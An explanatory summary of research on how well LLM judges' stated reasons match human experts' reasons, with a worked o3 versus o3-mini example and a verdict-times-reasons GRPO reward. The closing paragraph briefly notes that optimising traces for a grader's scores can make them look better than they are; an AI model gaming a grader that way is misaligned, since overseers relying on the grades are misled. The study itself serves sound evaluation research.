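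In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human experts preferred response B, partly because response A omits the product's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points, including the missing name and the length, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini cited B's emoji and its "under 100 characters" heading in B's favor, without checking A's length. Across 19 models, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4.

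When Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO and rewarded only the verdict, rationale consistency declined. Their remedy multiplies two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}$$

The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is higher when the judge gives more of the experts' reasons and puts them near the top of its list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons. A judge that matches two of them with the first and third items on its list scores $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3})/4$, or about 0.42. If the matches are the fourth and fifth items, the score is $(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{2}{5})/4$, or about 0.16. A correct verdict with no matching reason scores 0.

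With this reward, rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. Accuracy was also higher than with verdict-only training, by 3% and 7% on two benchmarks for judges.

This matters for every study that uses a model to grade traces. Graders are usually checked by how well their verdicts match people's, but matching verdicts don't show that a grader found the same errors. Rewarding traces for high grades can make them look better than they are. A judge with better reasons should be less likely to overrate a trace, but Wang and colleagues measure agreement with people rather than correctness, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed. Their method also needs experts to write down their reasons.
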